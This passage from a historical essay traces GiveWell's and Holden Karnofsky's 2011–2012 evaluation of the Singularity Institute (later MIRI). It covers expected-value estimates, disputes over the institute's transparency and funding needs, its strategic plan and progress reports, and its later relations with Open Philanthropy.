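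He set out the mathematics in the August post, GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), using an analysis by Amodei. You start with a "prior", your belief about how much good actions usually do before you look at a particular claim. Say that the average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, is 1. Someone then estimates that a gift is worth X, but so roughly that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so the estimate's error has a standard deviation of X. If both follow a bell curve, you average the prior and the estimate, weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

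(1 × 0 + (1/X²) × X) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

The result is highest when X is 1. Beyond that, a bigger promise from the stranger is worth less, because its error grows with it. That November, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* extended the model to K independent estimates that agree, which changes the formula to KX/(X² + K).

| Claimed value (X) | One estimate | Ten estimates | A hundred estimates |
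|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

This helps explain why Karnofsky kept asking the institute for publications, products and endorsements. Large claims like the institute's need many separate checks, and each of these would provide one.

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, objected in the comments on the November post that a bell curve makes exceptionally effective charities too improbable. Under a bell curve, the chance that a charity is more than seven standard deviations above average is one in hundreds of billions. Yet smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution in farming did vastly more good than typical charities. Shulman argued that someone who held this prior could not believe in such successes even in hindsight, because error or fraud would always seem more likely. Karnofsky agreed that a bell curve was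 unreasonable for something like lives saved, and said he had used it for simplicity. He preferred a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, so very large values are less improbable.

Shulman thought even this was too narrow, and illustrated the problem with his "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of building a vast and lasting civilization, then some past work, such as tracking dangerous asteroids, did an immense amount of good per dollar. But under the prior, a charity that effective is almost impossible, which implies that humanity is almost certainly doomed. Shulman found it absurd to draw that conclusion from a belief about charities.

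Karnofsky did not commit himself to a particular prior and called the dispute unresolved. Shulman seems right that the simple model cannot rule out enormous payoffs, but that alone would not have justified giving to the institute. As Shulman noted, a vast future also raises the value of anything else that slightly improves humanity's chances of survival, possibly including childhood vaccination. Donors would still have to compare the institute with other ways of reducing the risk.

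### The quarrel over the interview

In December, a commenter on the winter appeal advised donors to read the February interview. Muehlhauser replied that Murray's answers were "problematic", did not represent the institute's positions well and were out of date. Louie Helm, who had posted the appeal, said that calling the conversation an interview with the institute was "a complete lie", because Murray ran a student summer program and knew nothing about the institute's funding needs. He compared it to asking a random Boy Scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. When a reader defended Karnofsky, Helm added that Karnofsky had chosen Murray "unilaterally" because they were both from New York. He guessed that only Murray had seen the notes before publication.

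Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar whom he should meet, and that Vassar had arranged for him to see Murray. Justin Shovelain and one of the institute's donors were also there. Karnofsky said he had then sent the notes to Murray, who commented on them and asked him to check with Willey and Vassar. Both sent corrections. The notes partly confirm this account, since they credit Murray and Willey with comments. Helm thanked Karnofsky and said he had been "uninformed about all those details".

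Muehlhauser's complaint was more reasonable, because Murray did not handle the finances and the institute had since published a strategic plan. But Murray's answer about funding was probably accurate at the time. The institute's president and chief operating officer had both corrected the notes without changing that answer, and Tallinn had formed much the same impression.

Helm also claimed, citing Shulman, that GiveWell would have opposed funding smallpox eradication. Shulman replied that he had said only that Karnofsky's example priors would rule out such a success, not that GiveWell would use them that way. Helm still thought Karnofsky was putting a "big finger on the scale" by marking down any charity that seemed too effective to be true. Karnofsky answered that he was asking for extraordinary evidence rather than dismissing extraordinary claims, and that he had told the institute what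 evidence would persuade him.

Karnofsky offered to hold another conversation about room for more funding and publish the notes. On January 6, 2012, a reader of GiveWell's blog asked whether his view had changed since 2010. Karnofsky said it had not. People at the institute had since implied that it could use more money, he said, but they "haven't indicated an interest in spelling this out for me".

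## What did the institute begin to publish, and did it satisfy Karnofsky?

When Karnofsky made that complaint, the institute had already begun to publish more about its plans and research. Ten days later, it released its first monthly progress report.

### The strategic plan

While still an intern, Muehlhauser spent over 100 hours with the rest of the staff on the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011). The board approved it, and the institute released it on August 26, 2011, under Vassar's name. The plan describes its release as part of the institute's effort to become more transparent.

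At the end, in the part most useful to donors, the Singularity Institute set out what it would do at two levels of funding. If donations stayed the same, Yudkowsky would finish his books and return to research, and the institute would redesign its website and invite four to eight more research associates. With another $500,000, it would hire two full-time researchers and run a two-week summer program for students who excelled in mathematics and computing competitions. It would also offer prizes for solving research problems, host professors on sabbatical and hold workshops.

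The plan partly answered Karnofsky's question about room for more funding. Six months earlier, the institute had told him it had no immediate plans for more money. But the plan did not list the cost of any item. At the institute's average salary of about $50,000, two more researchers would have used about a fifth of the extra money. Donors could not tell how the institute would divide the other $400,000.

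### Muehlhauser answers questions

Within hours of becoming director in November, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers to send him questions. He answered some of them on video in December and held two more rounds by May.

One reader asked Muehlhauser what he would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". He first took this to mean its shortage of journal articles, which he said had once been his largest concern. In March 2011 he had argued on LessWrong that publishing in journals would make the institute more credible and attract help from other researchers. He changed his mind after moving to the Bay Area the next month. He now thought that more people read blog posts and preprints than journal articles, and that an article took dozens of hours of revision after the important ideas were written down. Publication could also take four months to two years.

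The reader had meant something more ambitious, a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years, which would need good research to start soon. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute had to do more. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", because the staff had done the thinking but had nobody to write it up.

Another reader then asked where the progress was. This reader called Yudkowsky's draft paper on decision theory a good step, but wanted much more work like it and thought submitting it to a journal would improve it. Muehlhauser replied that he "couldn't agree more", which is hard to reconcile with the case he had just made against journals. Others discussed whether the institute would consider its best work too dangerous to release, and one suggested it could still demonstrate rigor on safer topics.

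When Muehlhauser was asked on another occasion for examples of progress, he named work on decision theory and on how to give an AI the right values. He joked that on a third problem, the institute had identified many solutions that probably wouldn't work. He also said that it had put more effort into building a community of supporters than into cutting-edge research. This was probably the most useful thing he told donors, since many of them thought they were paying for research.

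The video was less informative about money. Asked what he would do with $10 million or $100 million, Muehlhauser said he would hire more researchers and work out how best to spend it. He guessed that the institute would try to recruit the world's top mathematicians, physicists, philosophers and AI researchers. He did say that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction had brought in perhaps a quarter or a fifth of the money raised in the summer drive.

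Much of the discussion below the transcript was about grammar. Muehlhauser kept saying "at Singularity Institute", without "the", and one reader considered this 2-to-1 evidence that the organization was a scam.

Muehlhauser also published a list of open research problems, which he said took him 16 hours to write. Outsiders could now see which problems the institute thought it had to solve, but not how close it was to solving them. The problems he publicized that year included how an AI should make decisions when it can rewrite its own decision-making code, and how it can keep the same goals as its understanding of the world changes.

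### The monthly reports

The first progress report, published on January 16, 2012, covered December 2011. MIRI opened it with a comment Muehlhauser often heard from supporters, that they thought the mission was important but were "in the dark" about what the staff were doing. He accepted the blame, writing that "we haven't done a good job of communicating our progress".

The report describes activity in detail. It has seventeen headings for a staff of seven, and even mentions staff dinners and thank-you notes to past donors. Helm had finished a donor database that automatically imported gifts from PayPal and Google Checkout. Willey and Muehlhauser had confirmed ten speakers for the next Summit, and preparations had begun much earlier than they had in 2011.

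It has almost nothing on spending. The only dollar figures are for the progress of the winter drive and the advertising Google donated, which had risen from $10,000 to $40,000 a month. The institute had started improving its bookkeeping to budget and forecast better, which suggests it could not yet have published a reliable monthly account.

The institute had also begun training a new treasurer, Jesse Liptrap. Muehlhauser said this meant someone outside the organization was watching its finances. But Liptrap was a long-time donor and a friend of the institute, and the new board member, Tomer Kagan, ran a company that had backed the summer match. Both had reason to care how the institute spent its money, but neither was as independent as an auditor.

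Muehlhauser had finished three LessWrong articles and six chapters of an online introduction to the subject, but the research papers were still in progress. The report also includes predictions that nobody could yet check, such as that the institute's work with other charity-minded groups "should bring significant funding" for reducing the risk of human extinction.

The institute had finished its 2010 tax return and sent it to Reinhart to add to his examination. This disclosure, in a list of small jobs near the end, is the most useful one for anyone who wanted to check the accounts.

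Later reports gave donors more measurable information. In its March report, published on April 6, MIRI announced that its researchers had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming in 2012 than they had published in all previous years combined, though the earlier total was small. It also published the exact total from the winter drive, $143,048.84. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, May 2012* (2012) describes a new series by Muehlhauser with cost estimates for many specific projects. The plan and the winter appeal had both lacked such estimates.

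That was the sixth monthly report and apparently the last. In July, MIRI introduced a monthly newsletter, which Muehlhauser described as replacing the monthly updates.

### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012, Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He used only information the institute had made public. He was more critical than in 2011, and now thought that withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than giving it.

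Karnofsky began with three objections to the institute's ideas. First, he thought that if the institute built what it believed was a Friendly AI, the chance of disaster would be above 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. His reason was that nobody would have been able to test the theory by experiment. He quoted a LessWrong reader's comparison with cryptography, where researchers sometimes prove that a system is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". Second, he thought the institute had ignored tool AI, the safer design he had discussed with Tallinn. Third, he put the chance that "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" would be useful ways of describing future AI below 10 percent.

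Karnofsky had read much of the institute's writing without finding a clear response to any of these objections. He counted this against the institute's competence, since one of its main goals was to raise awareness of the danger.

Karnofsky said he still had two other complaints from the February 2011 interview. One was that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. People had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had found no public statement from either that supported its specific views. He suspected from their talks at the Summit that they disagreed with it. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety depended on transparency and strong institutions.

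The institute had also done too little to submit itself to outside tests. Karnofsky welcomed the strategic plan and the monthly updates as steps toward transparency, but saw no clear measures by which the institute agreed to be judged. He found its goals either very basic, such as designing a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers. His criticism was mostly fair. The plan does have a few countable targets, including five independent board members, but none would measure the quality of the research.

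His remaining complaint, which he did not trace to the interview, was that the institute's staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational without good evidence that they were. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality but thought they no more proved that Yudkowsky was rational than good essays on basketball would prove that their author could play well. He wanted evidence such as successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. Without it, he worried that the institute would dismiss its critics as less rational, listen mainly to people who already agreed with it and trust its untested theories too much.

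Karnofsky also thought that the staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendly AI. They wrote LessWrong posts and taught rationality, and Yudkowsky was working on popular books. Publications per person seemed low to Karnofsky, and his last complaint was about the theft.

Karnofsky liked many of the people involved, especially for their sincerity, and thought Muehlhauser and Helm were an improvement. But they were so new that he preferred to judge the institute on its record. He advised donors who cared about the cause to use a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity until the donor recommends where to send it. He also offered to read an official reply of up to 50,000 words.

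In the LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, one reader thought Karnofsky had mostly summarized doubts that regulars already shared. Another, who read the site mainly for its cognitive science, had often heard there that giving to the institute was a good idea, but was "rather greatly persuaded" by Karnofsky.

### What Muehlhauser conceded

Muehlhauser had seen a draft of Karnofsky's post and told him that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky published this reply at the top of the post and called it a significant mark in the institute's favor.

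In the comments, Muehlhauser compared the institute before September 2011 with the institute eight months later. It had ignored its accountant's recommendations and hardly tracked what its major projects cost. Now it was looking for a good bookkeeper, the board could see a summary of project costs, and the staff kept work logs. He thought these changes showed only that the institute was finally reaching basic competence.

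Yudkowsky added that these improvements could not have happened without more money. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that most of them had cost very little and came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he phoned the institute's advisors after his appointment, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky later explained that he had meant only that the money had kept the institute going until it found someone who could run it.

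Muehlhauser also said that when he arrived in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate, because he could see the institute from the inside "and it wasn't pretty". That same month, Reinhart praised the institute's use of money, based on its tax returns. The returns could show that the institute did not overspend, but not whether anyone was managing the work.

A commenter with experience of Wikimedia and other small charities thought the history was quite normal, since such groups often start as enthusiasts and take years to learn how to run an office. Another worried that if the institute had overlooked basic books on management, it might also have overlooked basic knowledge about AI, which could explain why mainstream researchers disagreed with it.

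### The July reply and Karnofsky's answer

Muehlhauser published a full reply in July, and Yudkowsky answered the tool AI argument separately. Including the list of improvements, the official response was 13,940 words long, a little over a quarter of what Karnofsky had offered to read.

Muehlhauser accepted several of the complaints about the organization. He said the institute lacked impressive endorsements partly because it had not tried very hard to get them, but pointed out that the leading AI textbook now had several pages on AI risk and Friendly AI. He agreed that the staff had often overestimated their own rationality, but thought success in life was only weak evidence of rationality. He also said that commercial products would be a large distraction.

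He also gave a reason for the shortage of research. A serious Friendly AI team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and need exceptional mathematicians, so the institute first had to attract money and people. LessWrong, the fan fiction and the Summit had all helped it do that. He now described the team's purpose more broadly, as developing expertise in AI safety, including in which approaches were worth pursuing, so the institute did not have to be right about one design.

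Karnofsky agreed that some of his criticisms had less force against an organization with such a broad mission, but he thought the breadth also raised the standard it had to meet. If a charity sets out to solve one technical problem, donors can compare it with others working on that problem and check what it delivers. But donors to a charity that aims to reduce AI risk in whatever way seems best have to trust its judgment, so they need stronger evidence that its team is exceptional. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays, the fan fiction and the Summit, but did not think they were enough evidence.

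The two men also disagreed about what to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser thought the institute only had to show that it reduced existential risk better than the alternatives, at least for people who put that goal first. Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asked for money. One reader asked Karnofsky to describe an organization that would meet his standard, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if donors saved their money instead. This is a good objection to waiting, but it does not show that the institute could use the money well in the meantime.

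They did settle a smaller point. Muehlhauser had warned that a donor-advised fund could legally ignore a donor's wishes. Karnofsky doubted that the large providers would do so, and Muehlhauser agreed after looking into it.

Muehlhauser was starting to worry that a charity might win more support by repeating a few points, for example in a newsletter, than by explaining itself in detail. In the comments on his reply, he suggested that people might give because they felt warmly toward a charity, and that every detailed statement gave them something new to disagree with. The institute had just replaced its monthly reports with a newsletter, although he did not give this worry as the reason.

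Muehlhauser still published bad news, however. In late July, *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012) went through the plan goal by goal. The institute had met six of its nine transparency goals, including publishing its tax returns and a conflict-of-interest policy. It was still working on a records policy, and it had no audit because it needed a bookkeeper to clean up its records first. It had dropped the goal of five independent board members because Muehlhauser had heard too many "nightmare stories" about large boards. That was a significant loss, since independent members could have acted as a check on both the management and the major donors.

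The review also covers failures that a donor could not have found in a tax return. The institute had done little to estimate AI risk, Yudkowsky's books were on hold, and one donor had not paid a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders. Muehlhauser thought the institute was somewhat behind where he had hoped, largely because it had put so much work into the Center for Applied Rationality, the new organization that took over its rationality training. The review gave donors a much better basis for judging the institute than the monthly reports had, because it compared what the staff had done with what they had said they would do.

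### Later relations

Donors kept giving after the critique. In the summer of 2012, they gave the full $150,000 eligible for matching, so that summer's drive raised $300,000 in total, $50,000 more than the summer drive of 2011.

After that year's Summit, the institute sold the conference to Singularity University, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute took its present name in 2013 and focused on mathematical research, which brought it closer to the kind of narrow mission that Karnofsky had said was easier to judge.

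Karnofsky kept asking questions. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he asked Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky who was doing what. Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a number of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. According to the July 2012 review, his series on that subject had been due in late August that year. In *01-16-2014 conversation on existential risk*, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed whether to focus on threats to humanity's survival or on global catastrophes in general, and Karnofsky preferred the broader category.

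Muehlhauser left the institute in 2015 to work for GiveWell. The next year, Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and was led by Karnofsky, gave the institute $500,000 but published strong reservations along with the grant. Its reviewers thought the research they examined was about what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

In an essay that September, Karnofsky said he had changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI. He had once assumed that experts who ignored the subject had good reasons, probably including the difference between tools and agents. He came to take the danger more seriously as he got to know AI researchers and saw how people received Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But Open Philanthropy still had doubts about the institute's own work, as its reservations about the grant show.

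The institute has since grown much larger. Its December 2025 fundraiser alone raised more than three times its total income for 2011.
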